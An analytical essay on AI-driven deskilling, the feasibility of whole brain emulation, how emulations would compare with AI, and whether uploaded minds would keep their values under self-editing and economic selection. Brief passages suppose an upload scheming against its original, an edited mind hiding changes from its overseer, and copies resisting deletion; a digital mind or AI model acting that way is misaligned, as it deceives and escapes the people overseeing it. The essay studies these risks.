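Working with AI can also weaken the skills people contribute to the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months, but a fall of that size among experienced doctors is worrying.

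People who learn a skill with AI help may never acquire it themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better during practice, and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

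How adults use AI seems to matter too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Users who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who normally relied on automation. They could still handle the aircraft well by hand, but they often had trouble keeping track of its position and recognising failed instruments. Supervising an AI takes much the same kind of alertness. A supervisor who loses that alertness corrects fewer of the AI's errors and probably wrongly overrules more of its right answers. Airlines make pilots practise in simulators to prevent this, and other professions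 could require regular work without AI. That would leave less time for faster, assisted work, so a firm in close competition has a reason to skip it.

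## Copying a brain into software and how it would compare with AI

When a person works with AI, the AI has to wait for each human decision, and a brain implant would not change that. Moving the whole mind into software would remove this biological delay. It is the only proposed enhancement that could in principle let a human mind run as fast as a computer program and in as many copies.

An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as the behaviour they lead to. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

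### From living tissue to a running program

Researchers first record neurons in the living brain, because they will need the recordings to set up the model and check it. In mice, microscopes can record up to about a million neurons at once using fluorescent indicators, though usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most.

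After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the original. An electron microscope then images every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the first detailed plan for the technology, reports that experts who met in Oxford in 2007 thought a scan would have to resolve about 5 nanometres within each slice.

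Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes joins two neurons or splits one by mistake, so people have to proofread the result. The finished wiring map is called a connectome. Modellers must then specify how every cell and connection behaves, including how much input makes a neuron fire, whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly, and how the connection changes with use. Finally, a computer recalculates the state of every part thousands of times for each simulated second.

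A brain with no senses or muscles would have nothing to respond to, so the program also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected little trouble providing these. Game engines could already produce adequate sights and sounds in 2008, and the pair estimated that simulating a world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would need. However, they warned that a newly started emulation might have to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

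### How much detail the copy needs

A program that emulates an old games console reproduces its memory and logic but ignores the electric currents in its chips. This works because small variations in the currents do not affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it because small eddies alter large ones, so predicting the large ones exactly requires calculating the small ones too. Brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation at a scale that computers can handle.

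The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last two columns give the earliest year they thought $1 million would buy enough processing power, first if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and then if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary trend |
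|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of single neurons and state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The third row, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 10³ operations at each of 10⁴ time steps per second:

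10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

The inputs listed for the second row multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. The faster price trend has already proved wrong. Frontier, which in 2022 became the first supercomputer officially to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second, cost about $600 million.

Most of the experts in Oxford expected the right level to be in the second, third or fourth row, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to track the states and positions of protein complexes. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to model the brain at the molecular level and is therefore infeasible. AI Impacts (2015) collected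 estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities and found that they ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

It is not yet clear how much biological detail a software copy of a brain would need. Houweling and Brecht (2008) showed that stimulating a single neuron could influence what a rat reported feeling, so small disturbances sometimes matter. But people remain themselves even though their brains are noisy, which suggests that many small details do not matter. The way to find out is to model a small animal's brain at several levels of detail and see which details can be left out before its behaviour changes. Nobody has yet produced a model good enough for that test.

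### Where the maps stand

The largest adult brain with a complete, proofread connectome is the fruit fly's. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one female, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. In mice, the largest densely mapped volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which Zanichelli and colleagues counted 104 as fully proofread.

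The cost of mapping a brain's connections has fallen steeply, from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Better tracing software may since have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Imaging remains a problem for human brains, which have about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same speed, imaging one would take 24,000 microscopes ten years.

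Researchers have made the most progress with small animals. According to the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a faithful emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. If that works, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, but he says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, also estimates that human emulation is a few decades away.

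### What a wiring map leaves open

Biologists have had a map of the neural wiring, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet no program reproduces everything it does, mainly because a connectome shows which neurons are connected but gives very little information about the signals between them.

Suppose a neuron receives connections from two others, A and B, and fires when the strengths of its active connections add up to more than 1. If each connection has a strength of 0.6, the neuron fires only when A and B are both active. If each has a strength of 1.2, either one is enough. If A's connection has a strength of 1.2 and B's has −1.2, the neuron fires only when A is active and B is silent. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases, but the neuron computes something different in each.

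An electron microscope shows some clues to these strengths, such as the size of a synapse, but little of the receptors and ion channels that determine them. It also misses most of the chemical signals that drift between neurons and change how whole circuits respond. Recording the living brain helps, but many settings can produce the same recorded activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. They can do this throughout the nervous system of a worm or a fly. In a mouse, they can record only about 1% of the neurons at once, so for larger brains they must learn to infer how a cell works from how it looks and which molecules it contains.

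Wiring alone can still predict a lot about brain activity. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron followed the same simple firing rule and each connection's strength depended on its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. It made similar predictions about grooming. Both behaviors are fast reflexes, however, and the model could not learn.

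Benson-Tilsen's first objection to emulation in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is that hardly anyone knows much about neural processes that take more than about five seconds, though neuroscientists partly understand what happens in a neuron in less than a second. Over minutes and hours, connections between neurons strengthen or weaken, genes switch on, and cells make new proteins. Over days, connections grow and disappear. An emulation without these processes might answer a question sensibly but form no lasting memory of it. One with slightly wrong versions might seem fine for an hour but become a different person over a year. Such errors could also change its values.

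A short test would not reveal such errors, and a long one would be expensive. Benson-Tilsen points out that the parts are also hard to test separately, because nobody knows exactly what each one should do.

### The fly that Eon Systems uploaded

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly. The company's chief executive then seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body in a physics simulator, where it produced several behaviours.

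A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. It credited other groups with making the connectome and the earlier brain models. The connectome covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains most of the circuits that move a fly's legs, so other software had to turn the brain's signals into steps.

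Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a virtual fly, even though worms have no legs (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Deep learning can adjust a model until the body moves as intended, even when the wiring comes from the wrong animal, so lifelike movement is not evidence that the brain model is right.

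Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by asking for careful definitions, success criteria and ways of validating results. Its criticism carries some weight because the foundation shares Eon's goal. A stricter test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies and compare their behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues had scored earlier brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. Eon's fly usefully demonstrates how to join a brain model to a body, but nobody has shown that it behaves like the particular fly whose brain was imaged, or that it can learn as a fly does.

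### What any mind gains as software

If these problems were solved, a person could exist as a program. Anna Salamon describes what this change would offer in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman.

A faster computer would run the same mind faster. If one group had emulations four years before its rivals and ran them a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would have four thousand years of thinking time before the others caught up. Copying would be just as valuable. A surgeon or physicist takes decades to train, but an emulation of one could be copied a thousand times as soon as there were computers to run the copies. An emulation could also save its state when it was concentrating best and return to that state whenever it got tired. It could test changes to its mind on a copy and restore the original if the result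 was bad.

All these advantages come from being software, so AI systems already have them. Companies run many copies of one model, keep old versions and test changes before releasing them. Being software would free an emulation from several human limitations but give it no lead over AI. The comparison then depends on how much each can do with the same hardware and how easily each can improve.

A brain emulation seems to require far more computation than a language model, because it has to calculate what the brain's cells do to reproduce its thoughts. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ operations per second. An emulation that tracked only spikes would need 100,000 times as many. The two may not get the same amount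 of thinking done in a second, and someone might find a way to compress an emulation, but the gap is large enough that an emulation would still need more computation even if this estimate were well off.

Early emulations would also be slow. Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a network of 86 billion highly simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran up to about 120 times slower than a real brain, depending on how active the neurons were. At that speed, an emulated person would take four months to live through a day. Adding processors helps only up to a point, because they have to exchange signals after every short step of simulated time.

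### The diver, the bird and the house

Moravec doubted that even a well-made copy of a human could compete in a world built for programs. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he compares an uploaded human to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The human brain evolved to steer a body through a physical world, so an uploaded brain would still need a simulated body and surroundings, while an AI made for computers could work on the data directly.

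The upload could become more competitive by giving up parts of the simulation. It might first replace its body with something simpler, then its senses, and then some of its inner mental processes, using programs that AIs had designed. Each replacement would also make it less like the person it came from. Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear but could not count as human. Drawing on his work, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the same dilemma, in which an upload either stays human and weaker than AI or keeps up by becoming radically non-human.

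By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating a body and world for an emulated brain would take well under 0.1% of the computing power needed to emulate the brain itself, even at the spike level. The emulated brain's short-term memory would still hold only a few items, and its attention would still follow one demanding task at a time. Running it faster would not remove either limit.

Engineers could try to remove them by editing, but brains did not evolve to be easy to edit. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part breaks others. AI developers can design a system for easy modification from the start. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expect that AI could overtake emulations even if it arrived later. Today's AI models are tangled too, so the contrast is weaker than it was for the hand-written programs people had in mind in 2015. Still, developers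 can retrain a model, enlarge it or replace its whole design without having to preserve anyone's memories and personality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it may be easier to build an intelligent machine than to upgrade a human mind. He compares this to flight, where it is much easier to work out the principles and build a Boeing 747 than to modify a living bird to carry passengers while keeping it alive and healthy throughout.

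Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that copying a brain could be easier than discovering how intelligence works. In their analogy, someone who knows nothing about architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one that might collapse.

The two analogies are compatible, because the bird has to become far more capable than it was, while the house only has to stand. Copying a brain may be a good way to get a mind as capable as a human's, but a poor way to get the much more capable mind that competing with AI requires.

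### Which is likely to come first

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case that emulations would arrive before human-level AI. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared the brain to valuable software on an obsolete computer. A programmer could study the old program and rewrite it, but it is often easier to write an emulator for the old machine and run the program unchanged. Emulating a brain would similarly require understanding how its cells work, but not how they together produce intelligence.

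In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson also estimated how long AI research would take to reach human-level ability. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards that level in the past twenty years, and they usually answered 5–10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He thought brain emulation might come within about a century, since its requirements were clearer: enough computing power, good enough scans and good enough models of cells.

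The AI half of Hanson's argument has held up badly. He extrapolated from a period in which progress depended largely on people working out how to do each task. Developers have since trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and general-purpose chatbots now match or beat doctors on some written medical cases. Hanson claimed that copying a brain had the advantage of producing intelligence without anyone having to explain it. Machine learning turned out to have the same advantage, since developers don't fully understand how their models work, and it didn't require brain scans.

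Leading AI researchers have put little faith in brain emulation. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46% of participants at conferences on general AI included brain emulation in their answers, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

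More money for emulation would not necessarily make it arrive before AI. Salamon noted that progress in its three main ingredients (computers, brain imaging and models of neurons) would speed up brain-like AI too. AI developers might learn something useful from a half-finished emulation long before it worked as a person. AI could in turn speed up emulation, as it already has by tracing neurons, but technicians would still have to preserve, slice and image real tissue. If AI became good enough to solve the remaining problems, it would already have arrived before emulation.

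Any human emulation will therefore very likely appear in a world that already has highly capable AI. Hanson's forecast could still come true if AI progress stopped well short of human ability for decades, or if governments halted AI development but let work on emulation continue.

Sotala and Yampolskiy considered uploading the most promising form of enhancement, but expected it to give humans more time rather than lasting parity with AI. Trustworthy researchers running as fast emulations could work on making AI safe before anyone else caught up. Uploads that already had some of AI's advantages might also find it easier to control new AIs, at least for a while. Salamon agreed that the situation would be unstable, because emulated researchers could also design better AI sooner. With a year's lead, a team running a hundred times faster than real time would get a century of work done, but at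 the slowest speed of the 2024 simulation it would get through only about three days' work.

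## Whether digitised minds would keep their values

A century of emulated research would help only if the researchers still cared about the same things at the end. Their values could change if the copying process got their motives slightly wrong, or if they edited themselves, handed parts of their thinking to other programs, or merged with other minds. Even if no single mind changed, competition could multiply the few whose values were unusual to begin with.

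No digitised human mind exists, so nobody can directly test whether one would keep its values. The case rests on arguments from economics and evolution, plus some indirect evidence from patients who receive deep brain stimulation.

### Values, consciousness and identity

Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviews whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person. Whether it would keep its values is a separate question. An upload could pursue the original person's aims without being conscious, or be conscious and lose interest in them. Being the same person doesn't guarantee having the same values either, since a woman of sixty is the same person she was at twenty but may care about quite different things. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54% thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and 27% thought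 the person would survive. Someone who agrees with the majority could still want the emulation to finish their work.

An upload with unchanged values would not necessarily be good or loyal. *3. Uploading*, a forum post, warns against assuming that humans are automatically aligned with human values. A greedy man's upload would be greedy too. A selfish upload would also have different interests from its original, because each would care most about itself. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a more intelligent agent can stay almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one, and offers a faster emulation of a person as proof. It concedes, however, that the emulation might scheme against an original who forced it to work constantly.

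*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the more hopeful possibility that an upload would come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. That guarantee would be limited by how accurately the upload copied the original mind.

### Errors in the parts that carry motivation

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with the other methods he surveys. His main reason is that much of what makes people want things lies beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in structures that would take more work to model. These structures differ more from one another than do the parts of the cortex, which has a fairly similar structure throughout. Siletti and colleagues (2023), who sampled more than three million cell nuclei from across the human brain, also found high diversity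 among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which lie below the cortex. A team in a hurry might produce an emulation that reasoned well but had only roughly the right drives.

Large errors would be obvious. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that most early models with faults in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions would go mad or attempt suicide. Their makers would notice and try again. If a digitised mind enjoyed company slightly less than the original person had, the error would be much harder to detect, because friends might attribute the change to the strangeness of living in a computer.

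Benson-Tilsen also points out that developers would fill many gaps in the model by trying different settings and keeping whatever worked. The result would depend on what they counted as working. A calm, industrious emulation would probably pass more tests than one that missed its old body as much as the original person would have. The remaining errors would therefore tend to be ones the developers found convenient.

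Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using functional tests to decide how much detail an emulation needs. To detect value drift, such tests would have to include difficult choices about things like money, promises and family, and compare the emulation's answers with those the person gave before the scan. People don't answer such questions the same way every time, so a reasonable standard would be that the emulation's answers differ from the person's no more than the person's own answers differed over a month.

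### What brain stimulation does to living people

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes far below the cortex and connect them to a battery-powered device in the chest that sends steady pulses of current. Most patients have Parkinson's disease, and the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a structure about a centimetre long that helps control movement and is linked to circuits involved in motivation. Patients and their families can therefore report what happens to a person when the activity of such a structure changes.

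Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery. Afterwards, 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, although they could move much better. When Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked about personality a year after surgery, 22% of patients had noticed a change in themselves, while 44% of caregivers had noticed one in the patient. If patients overlook changes that others can see, emulations might do the same.

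Personality questionnaires give mixed results. Houeto and colleagues (2006) found no change in the traits of 20 patients. Pham and colleagues (2015) tested 40 patients three months after surgery and found them less persistent and more inclined to act without thinking ahead.

The effect of the current is hard to isolate because Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it also change people. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of patients who took one class of these drugs, compared with 7% of those who did not. Doctors can usually reduce the dose after surgery. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. After two years, the stimulated group had fewer such behavioural problems.

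Ethicists disagree about how to interpret these findings. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and concluded that much of the ethical debate about DBS and personality was speculative, because few studies had collected evidence from patients. It therefore remains unclear how often patients really change. De Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some said the change had made them more themselves, because the illness had kept them from living as they wanted.

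Single cases show most clearly that deep brain stimulation (DBS) can change what someone likes. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much for Johnny Cash but developed a passion for his music after DBS. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

The studies suggest that a modest disturbance below the cortex can change moods, impulses and tastes in some people, while most remain recognisably themselves. An emulation might contain small errors in every part of the brain. Nobody knows whether these errors would cancel out or add up to something worse than deep brain stimulation causes.

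### Editing oneself under supervision

One DBS patient could judge his own altered mind. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator let him move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he decided to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

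An upload could change itself much more thoroughly than this, and might have to in order to keep up with AI. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who match machines in speed and capacity will probably be enhanced systems rather than plain copies.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes how self-editing could go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose somebody has a bad day and adjusts their mind to feel a little happier all the time. Permanent bliss, which once seemed an empty way to live, now seems less objectionable, so they make another adjustment. Eventually they do nothing beyond what survival requires, a state the original person would have refused to enter in one step.

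Bostrom suggests guarding against this with "safety pacts". Before changing yourself, you give agents you trust the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could also copy itself and let the copy oversee the change, with the power to undo it within a set period.

Whether an overseer notices gradual changes in values depends on which versions it compares. Suppose someone could measure similarity of values as a percentage, and each edit preserved 98% of the previous version's values. If each version approves only the next edit, every change looks small, but after 50 edits only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the original values remain. An overseer that compared each version with the original and accepted a loss of up to 10% would reverse the sixth edit. The overseer would also need to stay switched off between inspections,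 because its own experiences would otherwise change it.

Safety pacts have other weaknesses. An edited mind that had become cleverer than its overseer might hide what had changed, unless the overseer could inspect its software directly. A pact protects bad values as well as good ones. A man who believed that wives should obey their husbands could appoint an overseer to undo any edit that made him doubt it. Inspection also takes time, which competitors without a pact would save. Bostrom presents the idea only as something worth exploring.

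### Handing over functions and merging with others

In Bostrom's scenario of the mindless outsourcers, uploaded minds outsource far more of their thinking than people do now with calculators and phone navigation. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which he calls modules, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload first rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and runs its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking may enjoy it, but they are less efficient than their rivals and lose out over time.

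Renting an arithmetic module need not affect what an upload wants. Renting an executive module, which makes decisions for the upload, is more dangerous because people often discover what they want by making decisions and regretting them. The upload would no longer do this. The module could keep pursuing a list of goals after the upload had lost the last part of its mind that cared about them.

Bostrom's deeper worry is that such a society could be full of intelligent structures but contain no one who feels anything. He compares these structures to companies and states, which people value only for the sake of their members. This would be a loss of consciousness rather than value drift, but most people would also count it as a failure to get what they wanted.

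Sotala compares the process to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman published with colleagues in 1967. They put a virus's genetic material into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and any material they didn't need for copying slowed them down. By the 74th transfer, the strands had lost 83% of their length, according to the original paper. Sotala gives a larger loss, from 4,500 units to 220, which matches a strand from later experiments. The analogy is imperfect, because the strands only had to copy themselves, whereas uploads would also have to earn a living. But the experiment shows how quickly selection can remove a feature once it stops being useful.

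Minds could also merge. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose connecting two brains, which would reverse what happens when surgeons cut the fibres between the brain's hemispheres and leave two minds in one head. With enough connections, each mind could draw on everything the other knew. An economist and a physicist who merged might notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also replace a contract, because two minds that had become one could no longer betray each other. In Sotala and Valpola's example, if one mind wanted to protect Finland's economy and another wanted to protect Sweden's, the merged mind could do both fairly easily.

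It is harder to predict what the merged mind would want. Two minds might combine to promote communism and then discover that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's. Sotala and Valpola warn that merging even two minds with the same core values could create new preferences that nobody anticipated. Copying only memories might be safer, but Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can be transferred without values. For example, someone who acquired a memory of being robbed might also acquire some of the victim's distrust.

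### Which minds employers would copy

Selection could change the values of a population even if every individual kept theirs. Bostrom points out that people today do little to maximise their number of offspring. Few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Over enough generations, selection would favour people who wanted larger families, but human generations take decades. An upload could produce an adult copy almost at once, and a population of uploads might double within days.

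Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she accepts if she thinks its life would be worth living. A copy that can earn a lawyer's wage could also repay a loan for its own hardware. She keeps accepting until wages fall to the lowest level at which she still thinks such a life is worthwhile. A few lawyers like her would be enough to lower wages to that level across the profession. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remained could be copies of her.

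Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, imagines training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times. He told Gizmodo how far wages would then fall:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + extra payoff

The last term is whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. Suppose this term is zero, hardware for a year's work costs $500, and training a good lawyer costs $1 million. If the training cost must be recovered in one year, each of 1,000 copies must earn $1,500, but each of a million copies need earn only $501. The family with the most copies can therefore undercut the others.

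A slight advantage in ability would increase a digitised mind's number of copies far more than it increases a human's number of children. Sotala and Valpola suppose that the best worker in a field is 0.1 per cent better than the second best and doesn't object to being copied. Every employer might then copy the best worker, who would end up with millions of times as many copies as the runner-up.

Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario describes where this might lead. People inherited their taste for humour, art, friendship and the like because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not always do so. The most competitive way to live in future might be constant drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers might be fully conscious and still have little worth living for.

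Suppose that two kinds of upload are equally good at their jobs, but one works 8 hours a day and spends the rest on music and friends, while the other works 20. Both earn $1 an hour and pay $6 a day for hardware. The first kind saves $2 a day and the second saves $14, so the second can finance copies seven times as fast. As the number of workers grows, wages fall to 30 cents an hour, at which 20 hours of work only just pays for the hardware. Those who work 8 hours then earn $2.40 a day and must work longer, live on savings or shut down.

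Better copying would only delay this. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make the copies almost perfect, but that growth, learning and new combinations of modules would still produce some minds devoted to multiplying. Suppose in each cycle one upload in 1,000 switches from enjoying leisure to living for work, and nobody switches back. If both kinds multiply equally fast, 90% still enjoy leisure after 100 cycles. If the workers multiply 10% faster, they become the majority after 49 cycles. Cutting the switching rate to one in a million delays this only until cycle 121. Some people would probably have such values from the start, so the process might begin without any switching.

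In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes objected to Hanson's prediction that selection would favour capable people who accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard". Hughes asked how this differed from radical social Darwinism, since it would eliminate the uploads who wanted unions or a minimum wage. Hanson replied that he was forecasting this outcome, not recommending it. He said that only strict limits on the number of copies could prevent it, and that these limits would stop most possible uploads from existing.

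Emulations' lives might be less grim than their wages suggest. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, Hanson says that poor emulations need never feel hunger, cold or sickness and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another commenter answered that emulations indifferent to luxury would outcompete those distracted by it. Both could be right, since even a poor emulation could afford a beautiful simulated view but would lose pay for time spent looking at it.

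### Deleting copies before they change

Hanson's lawyer agrees to copies because she thinks even a poor life is worth having. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would instead reward a willingness to end one's life when a fresh copy could use the hardware better. He calls a group of related emulations with this attitude a superorganism, because each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

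The first benefit is productivity. Any emulation could go back to a saved moment of good concentration, but a superorganism could start a fresh copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Suppose an ordinary emulation works 8 hours a day at an average of 60% of its best, which is equivalent to 4.8 hours at its best. A series of fresh copies on the same hardware could work at that peak for all 24 hours and do five times as much. Thousands of copies could also try different ways of learning a skill, and the superorganism would keep the most successful and delete the rest.

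The same method prevents value drift. A superorganism would test a saved mind thoroughly, for instance by staging temptations and inspecting its software, and then use only copies of that mind. Each copy would run too briefly for experience to change its loyalties. Suppose an emulation's values have a 1% chance per year of changing in some important way. Over a century, the chance of such a change is 63%. For a copy that runs for one day, it is about one in 36,500, and the risk does not build up because the next copy starts from the saved state.

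But an emulation can take part willingly only if it doesn't much mind being deleted. Copies of a founder who badly wanted to live would want the same and would resist deletion. They would have to keep running, so they would risk drift and miss the gain in productivity. Shulman's method therefore keeps values stable within each lineage, but it also helps lineages whose members care little about their own survival to replace those whose members care a lot. Sotala and Valpola expect a similar effect from merging, which would favour minds that don't insist on remaining separate individuals.

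Shulman gives several reasons to think that some people would accept deletion. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that continuing memories and character matter, and that strict personal identity does not. They might see deleting a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. A 2009 survey asked philosophers whether a traveller survives or dies when a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. By 2020 the order had reversed, with 35% for survival and 40% for death. Others might accept deletion for the sake of something they value more than their lives, as a soldier does.

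Even a selfish founder would have reason to encourage such attitudes. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, because otherwise they may fight over her money.

Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity gain would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for it. They might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Most humans would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses and might see them as little different from routine deletion.

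None of this determines what else a superorganism would value. It could be devoted to its founder's family, to a religion or to preserving art, and might remain so for a very long time. Shulman warns that it could just as well preserve an appalling dictatorship. He also thinks that under intense competition, even superorganisms might have to adopt changes that made them more productive but put their sanity or values at some risk.

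### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that sharing values takes a lot of resources and is often unnecessary. He argues that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups but weak in large ones, and that a team shares more values than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and detecting and correcting this may also take a lot of resources. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, for instance because they don't know what the others are doing.

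He also thinks constant resetting would reduce innovation. If one copy spends a year learning medicine and another spends it learning law, nobody may know how to combine them into a single mind with both skills. A superorganism that allowed only short-lived copies of one central mind would have to choose a version that was reasonably good at everything but worse than a specialist at each job.

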